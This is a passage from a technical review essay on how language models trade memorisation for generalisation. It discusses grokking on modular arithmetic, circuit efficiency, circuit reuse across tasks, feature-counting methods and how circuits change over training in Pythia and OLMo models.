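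Running out of storage doesn't explain the damage. At the larger model's loss of about 3.0, or 4.3 bits per token, the worst pool contains roughly 20 million bits, less than 2 per cent of the 1.2 billion that the model could hold at 3.6 bits per parameter. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced a similar peak in a linear regression with duplicated data, where fitting the duplicates closely pulls the solution away from the one that is best for new data. Memorising can therefore compete with generalising even when the model seems to have plenty of room for both.

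### A race between the table and the rule

To isolate the effect of capacity, an experiment should hold the data fixed and vary the model. Song and Ye (2026) did this in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, using division modulo a prime number. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers on half of all the possible division problems for a given prime and tested them on the other half.

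The smallest models failed to learn even the training questions. Somewhat larger ones answered the unseen questions correctly as soon as they had learned the training set. In the largest, training accuracy reached 99 per cent first and accuracy on unseen questions caught up later, a delay called grokking.

A model large enough to memorise the training answers can still generalise without delay, so storage alone does not seem to determine when the delay appears. Song and Ye first measured capacity on random answers and got 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the figure from Morris and colleagues. Several differences in their setting could lower the figure, including strong weight decay (a constant pull of every parameter towards zero) and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training). For p = 107, the training set has 5,671 questions with answers worth about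 38,400 bits, so a model of 49,000 parameters should have enough room. Yet at 137,000 parameters, nearly three times that size, at least one of ten runs still generalised without any delay. At 145,000 parameters, all ten runs memorised first, one of them by a single epoch (one pass through the training set).

The researchers explain the gap as a race between memorising and generalising. They timed how long each model took to memorise an equally large set of random answers, and how long it took to reach 99 per cent on unseen division questions. Memorising time grows exponentially with the share of capacity that the answers would fill. Generalising time is roughly inversely proportional to model size. For p = 107, their fitted laws give these values.

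| Parameters | Share of capacity the answers would fill | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137,000 | 36% | 740 | 190 |
| 200,000 | 24% | 130 | 130 |
| 400,000 | 12% | 20 | 60 |

The smaller model could memorise the answers, but that would take almost four times as long as learning to divide. Limited capacity is one reason memorising is slow, even when the model is only a third full. Limited capacity therefore favours the rule in small models long before they run out of space.

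Across the ten primes in the main experiment, the model size at which the two times cross predicted the onset of consistent grokking better than capacity did. It ranked the primes almost perfectly, but the delay typically appeared in models about 32 per cent smaller than the crossing point. The laws also predicted that for primes above about 168, models would not consistently memorise first at any size. This was roughly right, with five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191 and none at 193, 197 or 199. With more questions to memorise, a model must be larger to memorise them quickly, and at that size it also learns the rule quickly.

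The researchers' scoring method makes memorising look slower than it was. They measured training accuracy with dropout on and accuracy on unseen questions with dropout off. When they scored the random-answer runs with dropout off, the models had memorised two to fourteen times sooner. Some models that appear to generalise at once may therefore have fitted their training questions first. The general pattern is more secure than the exact model size at which generalising becomes faster than memorising.

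### Why a rule can replace a table that already works

The larger models keep changing during training after they have memorised every answer. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gave an earlier explanation of why the general rule then replaces memorisation. The paper studied a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, the clock arithmetic from the start of this section.

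A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising the score of the correct answer lowers the loss even when the answer is already correct, because the model becomes more confident. Higher scores require larger parameters, and weight decay penalises those. Training minimises

prediction loss + (α/2) · (parameter norm)²

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters and α sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit is efficient, in this theory, if it produces high scores with a small norm. When a table and a rule both answer every training question, training can lower the combined loss further by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

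Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the dataset. Each question added to the training set requires another entry in the table, which takes more parameter norm, but a rule that already answers the question correctly doesn't have to change. There should therefore be a critical dataset size above which the rule is more efficient than the table. The rule also has to be slower to learn, since otherwise there would be no delay before the model generalises.

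When Varma and colleagues tested the theory, networks trained on random answers, which can only memorise, needed a larger norm for the same score as the dataset grew, while networks that had learned modular addition needed the same norm at every size. When a network that had learned the rule was trained further on a small enough subset of the same questions, it went back to memorising, and its accuracy on unseen questions collapsed. The collapse began at about the same subset size regardless of the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicts. Near that critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with networks partly memorising and partly using the rule, one of which answered 83 per cent of unseen questions correctly.

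A network can replace a table with a general rule even when it has plenty of parameters to store the table. Efficiency here means score per unit of norm, and the table's many entries together take too much norm. This gives general rules an advantage that grows with the amount of data, even in large models. But this explanation depends on weight decay, and grokking also occurs without it, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest that some other tendency of gradient descent has a similar effect. The division experiments don't settle this, because without weight decay Song and Ye could locate both the crossing point and the start of the delay for only two of six primes.

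### Generalising first and memorising later

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) uses an artificial language to tell exactly when a model has learned more than the grammar. The language has 60 words in six categories of ten. A sentence consists of one word from each of the categories A, B, C, D and E, in that order, plus a word from category U at the beginning or the end. Specifying a sentence takes 35.4 bits without knowing the grammar and 20.9 bits with perfect knowledge of it. A model that encodes a training sentence in fewer than 20.9 bits must therefore have memorised something about which sentences were in the training set.

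The researchers trained three transformers of different sizes on half of the 100,000 possible ABCDE combinations, with about 128 passes over the data and no weight decay. At first, each model improved equally on training and unseen sentences, and its loss on both moved towards 20.9 bits. The smallest model stayed there to the end. In the two larger models, loss later fell below 20.9 bits on training sentences and rose above it on unseen ones, with a wider gap in the largest model.

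The study did not measure capacity, but a rough calculation fits this split. Specifying which half of 100,000 combinations appeared in training takes about 100,000 bits. From their stated dimensions, the three models have roughly 2,000, 30,000 and 200,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, they could hold about 7,000, 100,000 and 700,000 bits. The smallest model had far too little capacity to memorise the set, the middle one had barely enough, and the largest had several times what it needed. Because all three learned the grammar early, limited capacity does not explain why the smallest model learned the rule, but it probably prevented that model from losing it later.

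In a companion experiment, words of category M always came before words of category N, and words of P before words of Q, and no pair occurred more than once in the data. Wang and colleagues gave the model artificial words whose representations lay on a line between the average M word and the average P word. After 300 training steps, or between two and three passes through the data, the largest model already predicted N words for inputs near the M end and Q words for those near the P end. It had formed a category that extended to words outside its training data. This structure broke down after many thousands more steps, although the model still performed well above chance on real words.

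Wang and colleagues contrast their result with the claim by Morris and colleagues that models memorise until their capacity is full and generalise afterwards, but the findings are easier to reconcile than this contrast suggests. Morris and colleagues compared the final losses of models trained on datasets of different sizes, whereas Wang and colleagues followed each model through its training. A network that repeats a small dataset thousands of times may learn general patterns early, then lose them as it memorises, and its final loss would reflect only the memorisation. If the dataset is too large to memorise, the early patterns survive.

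Image-generation research has found that diffusion models, which learn to produce data by gradually removing noise, can also generalise before they memorise. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, a 2025 study of diffusion models on an artificial grammar, a model trained on 16,384 examples produced valid new ones before it started copying, and the time before copying began grew in proportion to the number of training examples. A model trained on 256 examples produced valid output only by copying. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) found that larger models start memorising sooner. A network of width 4,096 had memorised over 95 per cent of its data after 4,000 epochs, while one of width 256 had memorised barely 10 per cent after 100,000.

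A language model in single-epoch pretraining trains on new text at every step, so it stays close to the early stage of these experiments. The results are therefore encouraging for generalisation in the broad sense, but the rules in the toy tasks are much simpler than those in ordinary text.

### From clock arithmetic to web text

Modular addition has one exact rule that covers every case, and the only serious alternative is a table of unrelated answers. Varma and colleagues say their explanation of sudden grokking depends on this sharp difference. They expect a language model to contain many families of circuits that vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. Rules such as "a sum of two even numbers is even" or "after *March* and a comma, *April* is likely" fall between memorised sentences and general algorithms. They are quick to learn and useful in many documents. Although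 training favours rules over tables of training examples, this doesn't show that a fully general procedure, which is slower to learn, will then replace a collection of such heuristics.

Such a replacement would free far more storage for some tasks than for others. A table of which weekday follows which takes 7 × log₂ 7 ≈ 20 bits, and one for months takes 43. A model with a billion parameters can hold billions of bits, so merging these two tables would save almost nothing, even if a real network stores them far less compactly. But a table of all sums of two numbers below 1,000, stored as unrelated entries, takes about 11 million bits, the capacity of 3 million parameters. For numbers below 10,000 it takes 1.4 billion bits, or 400 million parameters, three times the size of SmolLM2-135M. Compression pressure should therefore be strong for large, regular families of questions and negligible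 for short lists. Gould and colleagues' edits to a successor head worked better on numbers than on months or weekdays, which fits this pattern, but one component of one model is weak evidence.

Longer training changes this competition because the model sees rare content more times. A phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens appears 20 times when a model with a billion parameters trains on 20 tokens per parameter, and 2,000 times at 2,000 tokens per parameter. Content that was too rare to learn becomes worth storing, but the model has no more parameters than before, so the pressure to save space rises. Extra exposure also lets a model store more, however. For isolated facts, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* cites earlier measurements of 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures and 2 bits after 1,000. A model trained for longer could therefore meet some of the new demand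 by packing more separate facts into the same parameters, without merging any of them.

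## What would tell shared mechanisms from denser packing?

A model short of capacity can lower its loss by sharing mechanisms, packing separate heuristics more densely, or leaving rare material unlearned to make room for more common material. A single model may do all three. For example, it might continue a sequence of months with the operation it uses for numbers, store the weekdays in a table that overlaps with unrelated facts, and not learn the Islamic calendar at all.

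Loss alone can't distinguish shared mechanisms from denser packing, so researchers have to change something inside the model or test it on inputs where the two would produce different answers.

### What each outcome predicts

Suppose researchers switch off a component that the model needs for continuing numbers, then test the model on other lists it had already learned, such as months and weekdays. If all the lists depend on the same operation, the model should get worse at months and weekdays too, while unrelated tasks stay intact. If each list has its own lookup table, the damage depends on where the tables are. Removing a component that holds several tables would damage all of those lists, which looks like sharing. But it should also damage unrelated material in that component, and removing only a single direction should hurt one list and spare the others.

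Researchers can get stronger evidence by transplanting the part of the model's internal state that marks March as third into a prompt about numbers. If the model uses a shared successor operation, it would then produce *four*. If it uses separate tables for months and numbers, the transplanted state has no particular meaning in the number table, so the answer is unpredictable.

A shared operation should also work on pairs that never appeared together. For example, the training text might say in separate places that Velm is the third month of an invented calendar and that Orrin is the fourth, but never mention the two together. A model with a successor operation could get from Velm to Orrin through their positions, while a model that only stores a table of successor pairs would have no entry for this one.

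With denser packing, unrelated features should interfere more when they are active together, and smaller changes to the weights should cause errors. Those errors would be scattered over single items, whereas damage to a shared operation would cause errors in several lists at once. High interference doesn't rule out sharing, because a model that merges its tables may fill the freed space with something else.

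| Test | Sharing | Denser packing | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable a component found on numbers | Months and weekdays suffer too, unrelated tasks don't | Whatever overlaps with the component suffers, related or not | No change, since the model already failed on the missing list |
| Transplant the position of March into a number prompt | The model answers *four* | Unpredictable answer | The model has no position to transplant |
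| Continue an unseen pair from known positions | Usually right | Usually wrong | Wrong |
| Activate unrelated features together | Little change, unless new features fill the freed space | More errors | Little change |
| Make small changes to the weights | Errors appear in several lists at once | Errors appear early and on scattered items | No added sensitivity |
| Ask about rare lists | Right once the model knows the positions | Right, but easily disturbed | A guess, often a more common item |

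Even a successful transplant needs a follow-up test, because a model does not always use information in the form in which researchers can read it out. When Gould and colleagues combined the position of one word with the list of another, the result decoded to the intended word in every held-out case, but passing it through the successor head did not always give the next item. They also trained a simple readout on numbers to recover the last digit of an item's position, and it was right for 94 of 102 items from the other lists. With only eight misses, it must have been right for most of the 26 letters, yet editing the digit features failed to steer the head on letters.

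The model had almost certainly met Roman numerals in training, so their success with those doesn't show how it would treat a new list.

### Reuse across tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for shared mechanisms between two tasks that have little in common on the surface. In one, GPT-2 Medium is given a sentence in which Matthew and Robert were at school and Robert gave a ring to someone, and the correct next word is *Matthew*. In the other, it is given a description of three coloured objects, and the correct next word is the colour of one of them.

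They identified the important attention heads by patching, which meant running the model on two prompts with different answers, copying a head's output from one run into the other, and measuring how far the preference for the right answer fell. Of the 32 heads that were important for either task, 25 were important for both. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of the same sizes as these would have about two in common. In GPT-2 Small, a third circuit, for choosing a year later than a given one, has essentially no overlap with the name circuit, which is some evidence that the shared heads don't simply serve almost any task.

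The stronger evidence comes from an intervention. In the name task, "inhibition" heads mark the repeated name, which steers later "mover" heads to copy the other name into the answer instead. In the colour task, the inhibition heads were active but marked all the colours about equally, and the model was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that the circuit behaved as it does on names, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and the later heads responded as expected from the name circuit.

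So a signal from one task worked in another, as the transplant test requires of a shared mechanism. But both tasks consist of picking a word that is already in the prompt, so the result is little evidence of whether a model merges facts or rules that it has to store in its parameters.

Lan and colleagues ran the disabling test on stored sequences in Llama-2-7B. They removed the heads in the circuits for numerals, number words and months, one set at a time, and checked prompts that the intact model completes correctly. On sequences that go up in ones, this broke 96 to 100 per cent of the completions, compared with 3 per cent for random sets of heads. It also broke 92 to 100 per cent of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20 to 33 per cent for random sets. The random baseline matters because each circuit has 80 to 100 components. Sequences and sums therefore need some of the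 same heads, but heads that only recognise numbers could produce this result.

Newer work has the same difficulty with stages that many tasks need. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a test that selected attention heads using symbolic prompts, then intervened on the same heads in ordinary-language prompts. The effects partly carried over. Both kinds of prompt end in a yes-or-no answer, so the heads may be combining evidence in both cases or only producing the answer. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Nainani and colleagues, which found that the name circuit persists when the wording changes but gains connections.

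### When different circuits do the same work

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether finding different components is good evidence for separate mechanisms, using five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In its copying task, each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and the model should then produce the target. The rule is always the same, but the researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training text, plus a control set that followed natural frequencies.

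An automated search then extracted a circuit for each set. The search starts with every connection between components, replaces one connection's value with its value from a corrupted prompt, and discards the connection if the model's output hardly changes. Running the search three times for each of the five sets in each of the five models gave 75 circuits.

The usual measure of overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. In Pythia 1.4B, the average overlap was 0.37 for circuits from different frequency bands and 0.39 for circuits from the same band. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from the extraction procedure, and the low overlap across bands does not show that the model copies rare and common words by different routes.

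Circuits found on one set of words also worked on the other sets. When the researchers took the connections common to all five sets and added those found for only one set, accuracy in Pythia 1.4B rose by 76 percentage points on that set and by 73 points on the others. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five sets recovered nearly all of a full circuit's performance. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

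To check whether these tests can detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. They kept six models in which removing attention heads disrupted only copying and removing the other layers disrupted only answers from the table. In these models, the circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions of the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore find two mechanisms when they are this distinct.

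Some of the evidence is harder to interpret. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits found on rarer words reached 92 per cent accuracy on common words, but circuits found on common words reached only 72 per cent on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the search finding larger circuits for rare words, and the gap did not recur on subject-verb agreement. When they swapped whole internal states between frequency bands, the output followed the transplanted state almost perfectly in the four larger models. But the swap worked best in the last three layers, where the state may already contain the answer, so it reveals little about how the model found the word.

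The method's main limitation for detecting denser packing is that it treats each component as a unit. If two heuristics ran through the same connections in different directions, the search would return one circuit. The study is good evidence that a model can use one copying mechanism for common and rare words, but it can't rule out separate heuristics inside the shared components.

The results also show how easily overlap could mislead a study of overtraining. All the Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 4,300 per parameter for the smallest model in the study and 214 for the largest, embeddings included. Average overlap between frequency bands was 0.76 in the smallest and 0.37 in the largest, which could look as if heavier training had produced more sharing. But the smallest model has only 1,324 connections, and its circuits keep 31 per cent of them, so two random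 circuits of that size would already have an overlap of 0.18. The largest model's circuits keep 2.8 per cent of 80,581 connections, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.01. The smallest model also got only 30 to 67 per cent of the problems right, depending on word frequency, and its band-specific connections transferred less well than those of the larger models.

The way researchers test a circuit also affects its measured accuracy. Many studies keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, including those the search discarded. For the connections common to all five sets, this more lenient test raised accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Merullo and colleagues compared whole heads and extracted each circuit only once, so their 78 per cent overlap is less reliable than the result of their intervention.

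### Counting features and dimensions

Another approach is to count the features a model represents. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds the model's internal states from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few for each input. If training merges heuristics, one might expect the dictionary to need fewer features.

However, the count depends heavily on the size of the dictionary and how many features may be active at once, both of which the analyst chooses. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for scientists that splits into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer when the dictionary grows. A higher count in the longer-trained model could mean that it has more heuristics or that its states are easier to divide finely. Researchers should at least compare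 the models over a range of dictionary sizes, at the same reconstruction error. They should also confirm important features by another method, as Gould and colleagues did for their digit features with a separate readout and with individual neurons.

Effective rank measures how many dimensions the internal states spread over. One common definition starts with the singular values of a table of states, which give the amount of spread along each independent direction. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and

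effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6, because most of the spread lies along one direction.

Effective rank can't count features in superposition. Two features at right angles give a rank of 2, but so do three features in the same plane at 120 degrees to one another, if they are active equally often and one at a time. A model could therefore add many heuristics without changing its effective rank. The value also depends on the input text, and a single direction with very large activations can dominate it.

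Measuring the overlap between directions seems closer to the point, but there is a mathematical catch. For k directions in d dimensions, where k is larger than d, the average squared overlap is at least

(k − d)/(d(k − 1))

With three directions in a plane, this is 1/4, or an overlap of one half. In a network 2,048 dimensions wide, 10,000 features have a typical overlap of at least 0.020, and 100,000 have one of at least 0.022. The number of features active at once affects interference much more than the total number does. If m others are active at equal strength and their overlaps are random, the noise on any one reading is about √(m/d), which is 0.10 for 20 active features and 0.31 for 200. A test for denser packing should therefore measure errors on inputs that activate many features.

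In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) uses a model's token embeddings to estimate how much overlap between directions it tolerates. He sets the tolerance at the mean similarity across all pairs of embeddings plus two standard deviations, a threshold he describes as heuristic. From this he calculates an upper limit on the number of distinguishable directions, but this doesn't measure how many the model uses. The tolerance also falls as width increases even for random vectors, from about 0.07 in 768 dimensions to about 0.03 in 4,096.

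The method works least well on the models of most interest here. Across dozens of open models, Guha finds one group with a tolerance below 0.1 and another above 0.2. The second group is mostly narrower models, and nearly all of its members use the same table to read and predict tokens. Their embeddings are substantially similar on average, so the tolerance no longer measures accidental overlap, and Guha limits the capacity calculation to the first group.

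### Why released small models are an impure test

Even with better measures, comparing a released model trained on 20 tokens per parameter with another trained on 10,000 would be unreliable, because too much else differs between them.

In distillation, developers train a small model to match the probabilities that a larger model gives to every possible next token, as Google did for Gemma 2 9B. These probabilities provide much more information than the actual next token alone, so the token count understates the training. If a distilled model has a general mechanism, it may have come from the larger model's predictions much more than from scarce capacity.

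The training text differs too. Filtering can remove rare names and odd formats, and text written by other models may contain fewer of them. A small model may then fail on the Islamic months because the text hardly mentioned them, which would look like omission. Synthetic exercises can also make a rule easier to learn by presenting it more regularly than web pages do. Many developers also change the mixture during training. Hugging Face, for example, trained SmolLM3 in stages with different shares of web text, code and mathematics. If an arithmetic circuit appears late in a run like that, the added mathematics is an obvious explanation.

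Very long training runs are also more likely to repeat text, and repetition could add narrow heuristics even if the number of fresh tokens per parameter stayed the same.

The learning rate complicates comparisons even within a single run. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, and the loss often drops quickly as they do. A checkpoint from the middle of the run has not gone through this phase, so comparing it with the finished model mixes the effect of more tokens with the effect of a lower learning rate. Either could change how cleanly a circuit works.

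### A cleaner experiment

A better experiment would use one architecture and one data distribution, with almost no repeated data, and vary only the number of tokens. A model with 100 million parameters could train on 2, 20 and 200 billion tokens, or 20, 200 and 2,000 per parameter. Researchers would hold the learning rate steady in the main run. Shortly before each stopping point, they would copy the model and lower the copy's learning rate, so that they compare only models that have finished training. The longest run would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs by the 6ND approximation, roughly one five-hundredth of the compute Liquid AI used to train its newer 350M model.

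Each setting needs several runs from different random seeds, because with only one run, a difference between seeds could be mistaken for an effect of longer training. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten copies of their two-rule model, differing only in the seed. Seven learned both rules, and one of those seven failed the check for separate components. The researchers also recommend at least three circuit extractions for each condition, and five for models of a billion parameters or more.

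Researchers could add invented calendars to the training text, some more often than others, and keep each calendar's share of the text the same in every run. If they left out some pairs of neighbouring entries but stated those entries' positions elsewhere, they would know exactly which continuations require a rule. They could use the rarest calendars to see what the model omits.

The longest-trained model will also have the lowest loss, so it may have more general mechanisms simply because it has learned more, which a larger model with spare capacity would also have done. Researchers therefore need to compare it with a larger, less-trained model that has the same loss. Huang and colleagues trained a suitable pair, with 85 million and 206 million parameters, to almost the same loss. If transplants between lists worked more often in the smaller model, better overall prediction could not explain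 the difference.

Even at equal loss, the smaller model might predict common text better and rare text worse, so researchers should also compare the two on tasks where they are equally accurate. The smaller model was also trained on 34 billion tokens, about 6.6 times as many as the larger, so each list appeared more often in its training. To separate exposure from capacity, researchers would need a third model, the same size as the larger one but trained on 34 billion tokens. If both models trained on 34 billion tokens relied on shared mechanisms to the same extent, exposure would be the likely cause. If the smaller one relied on them more, scarce capacity would be the better explanation.

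The Pythia checkpoints meet part of this standard, since models of all sizes trained on the same text in the same order. But the learning rate fell on a single schedule over the whole run, so the earlier checkpoints come from unfinished runs rather than completed shorter ones.

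## What changes inside a small model as training continues?

Small models learn simple circuits early, often before or soon after the compute-optimal point, and keep them even as the individual components that implement them change. Researchers who have tracked models through training have not yet seen a small one replace separate heuristics with a shared mechanism late in the run. Broader measures of internal states show a late compression phase in some models, but not in OLMo 2 1B, a heavily overtrained model from the research institute AI2.

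### The range that public checkpoints cover

EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model, with 11 from the first 512 training steps and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step used about 2.1 million tokens. The token counts for AI2's models below come from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026).

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter at the end |
|---|---|---|
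| Pythia 70M | 300 billion | 4,300 |
| Pythia 160M | 300 billion | 1,900 |
| Pythia 410M | 300 billion | 730 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 300 billion | 210 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 300 billion | 110 |
| Pythia 12B | 300 billion | 25 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | 4,000 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9 trillion | 560 |

These ratios are approximate because they use the parameter count in each model's name, which is rounded, sometimes heavily. For Pythia, that count includes the embeddings.

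Pythia 70M passes 20 tokens per parameter at about step 670, so all but its first 11 checkpoints are overtrained. Pythia 12B reaches that ratio around step 114,000. OLMo 2 1B covers most of the range in a single run, with checkpoints from 21 billion tokens (close to compute-optimal) to 4 trillion.

### Circuits appear after a similar number of tokens

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked four tasks across the Pythia checkpoints. One was the task that Merullo and colleagues also used, naming the person who received something. In another, the model had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The other two tested whether the model chose a pronoun that matched the gender of a name, and whether it chose a verb that agreed with its subject after phrases such as "The keys on the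 cabinet".

The team measured the performance of models with up to 12 billion parameters and extracted circuits from those with up to 2.8 billion. At each checkpoint, they used gradients to estimate how much the result would change if a connection carried its value from a corrupted prompt. They then looked for the smallest set of connections with the largest estimated effects that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. They also scored the attention heads in each circuit for known behaviours, such as promoting the next item in a sequence or copying a name.

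In most of the models, induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the prompt, emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. The ability to choose a later year followed immediately. Heads that copy the correct name emerged at 2 to 8 billion tokens, as the models improved on the name task or just before.

Eight billion tokens is 50 per parameter for Pythia 160M but only 3 for Pythia 2.8B. Yet the smaller models did not form these circuits after fewer tokens, which is evidence against a shortage of capacity as the trigger. On the name task, Pythia 160M learned more slowly than models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues suggest instead that models learn common tasks first, and all the Pythia models met the same tasks equally often because they trained on the same data.

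### The components change but the algorithm stays

Once a model had learned a task, its performance usually held steady, but the attention heads that performed the task changed. In Pythia 160M, one head started copying names after 4 billion tokens (25 per parameter) and abruptly stopped at 30 billion (about 190 per parameter). The model's main successor head lost its function towards the end of training, just as another head became better at it.

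Tigges and colleagues tested whether the method changed too. They worked out the finished model's algorithm for the name task and checked each step at earlier checkpoints. In this algorithm, some heads detect the repeated name, others pass this information on, and a last group copies the other name or suppresses the repeated one. For each step, they compared the effect of disabling the relevant heads with that of disabling everything that could feed the next step. The relevant heads generally accounted for more than half of the total effect, and those in the last group for more than 70 per cent. These shares stayed stable after the circuit had formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

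This is good evidence that the algorithm stays stable up to about 1,900 tokens per parameter, but weak evidence about whether models switch from heuristics to shared mechanisms. The name circuit already works for many different names when it first appears, so later training has no lookup table to replace. The team also compared each circuit with earlier versions of itself, not with the circuits for the other three tasks.

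The successor heads are more relevant to the question. In several models, their measured behaviour declined later in training, but performance on the year task did not. Tigges and colleagues point out that fewer heads might be contributing more to the task, which would be a form of consolidation. The task might equally have come to depend on other components.

The smallest models show no clearer sign of consolidation. The set of components in a circuit fluctuated more in the 70M and 160M models than in larger ones. Smaller models had smaller circuits, but they also have fewer components, and circuit size showed no consistent trend during training. Pythia 70M never learned the name task. Its performance on subject-verb agreement fell markedly near the end of training, and no other model had a marked decline on any task. That decline may be part of a wider problem, the saturation of small Pythia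 models late in training.

Even a rise in overlap between the components used for different tasks would need to be compared with the overlap before training. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained Pythia 410M from scratch and estimated at every step which components mattered for each of 14 tasks. Before the model had learned anything, the overlap for the most strongly overlapping pair of tasks was already 3.6 times a task-independent baseline. The architecture alone can therefore produce overlap that looks like a shared mechanism.

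### A general operation that the small model never learned

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* compares small and large models more directly, by testing in-context learning, where a model has to use labelled examples in its prompt. It examined six checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and five of the 7B model. Some prompts used two labels twice each, so a model can succeed by copying a label that it has seen twice. Others used four labels once each, so the model has to retrieve the one that goes with the relevant class.

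From the earliest checkpoint onwards, both models copied repeated labels. The 1B model then learned when not to use this shortcut. Up to 315 billion tokens, it gave a label on 60 to 73 per cent of the prompts with unique labels, but from 839 billion onwards it did so on at most 17 per cent. It had still not learned to retrieve the right label by class after 4 trillion tokens. The 7B model could do so by 630 billion tokens, when it got 67 per cent right.

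The 7B model acquired the more general operation at about 90 tokens per parameter, while the 1B model still lacked it at 4,000. By then, the 1B model had seen more than six times as much text as the 7B model had when it succeeded, so a lack of exposure is an unlikely explanation. The percentages are rough because there were only thirty prompts of each kind. But the difference goes against the idea that a severe shortage of capacity reliably produces more general mechanisms, and better fits the idea that small models leave some mechanisms out.

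Sharing between languages also depends on more than scarce capacity. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tracked a score for shared representations in BLOOM, a family of multilingual models. The score rose from 0.13 to 0.79 between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in the 1.1-billion-parameter version, but never exceeded 0.26 in the 560-million-parameter version.

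However, small size did not rule out sharing, since Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.92 and is about as large as the smaller BLOOM model. The paper attributes the threshold in BLOOM to its architecture, but the two families also differ in training data and duration. SmolLM3 already scored 0.81 at its earliest checkpoint, so its later training can't explain how that sharing began.

### Features move after their meaning settles

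Tracking individual features shows more detail than tracking attention heads, but it requires recognizing the same feature at different checkpoints. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on one Pythia 410M checkpoint, then used it to initialize the autoencoder for the next checkpoint. The later autoencoders needed less than a twentieth of the usual training, and a feature in one usually had a clear successor in the next.

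Features for single words existed from the start. Even an untrained network gives each word its own vector, so an autoencoder can separate them. Features for concepts developed more slowly. One, for example, came to respond to both "authentication" and "getRole()", which both concern user access. To measure this development, Xu and colleagues took the 25 inputs that activated a feature most strongly in the finished model and calculated at each checkpoint

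progress = average similarity among those inputs − average similarity among random inputs

For most concepts, the measure rose gradually and then levelled off. The model was learning to represent related words in similar ways. A shared mechanism would need these similar representations, but they don't establish that one exists, because later layers could still apply a separate rule to each word.

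The directions of the features kept shifting after their meanings had settled, and stabilized only late in training. Searching an earlier checkpoint for a direction found in the final model may therefore miss a feature that was already there. The directions could have shifted in ways that reduced interference, as denser packing would require, but Xu and colleagues did not measure interference. Their feature labels also depend partly on human judgement.

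Another way to follow features is to train a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. Ge and colleagues (2025) used this approach to trace when features appear. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) cite that work as agreeing with their own account of expansion followed by compression. Agreement in timing does not show whether the surviving features belong to general operations or narrow rules.

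### Separate functions can occupy the same neurons

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (October 2026) give one reason to be careful when interpreting overlap. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, they asked whether a network can keep two functions separate even when the same neurons serve both. They tried to divide the network's internal states in three ways: assigning whole neurons to each function, rotating the space before dividing it, and using a more flexible linear transformation that can also stretch the space.

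For language models, they trained the divisions on pairs of sentences that shared either a meaning or a grammatical structure. They then used each part of the divided state to search for a matching sentence among 71 candidates. The selectivity score is

selectivity = (accuracy of the intended part − accuracy of the other part) / accuracy of the intended part

Assigning whole neurons gave selectivity scores of 0.33 for grammar and 0.16 for meaning, counting only the closest match. After a rotation, the scores were 0.85 and 0.67, and with the flexible transformation they were 0.94 and 0.66. The paper attributes these results to Pythia 410M in its table and to GPT-2 XL in its text, but it reports the same general pattern for several models.

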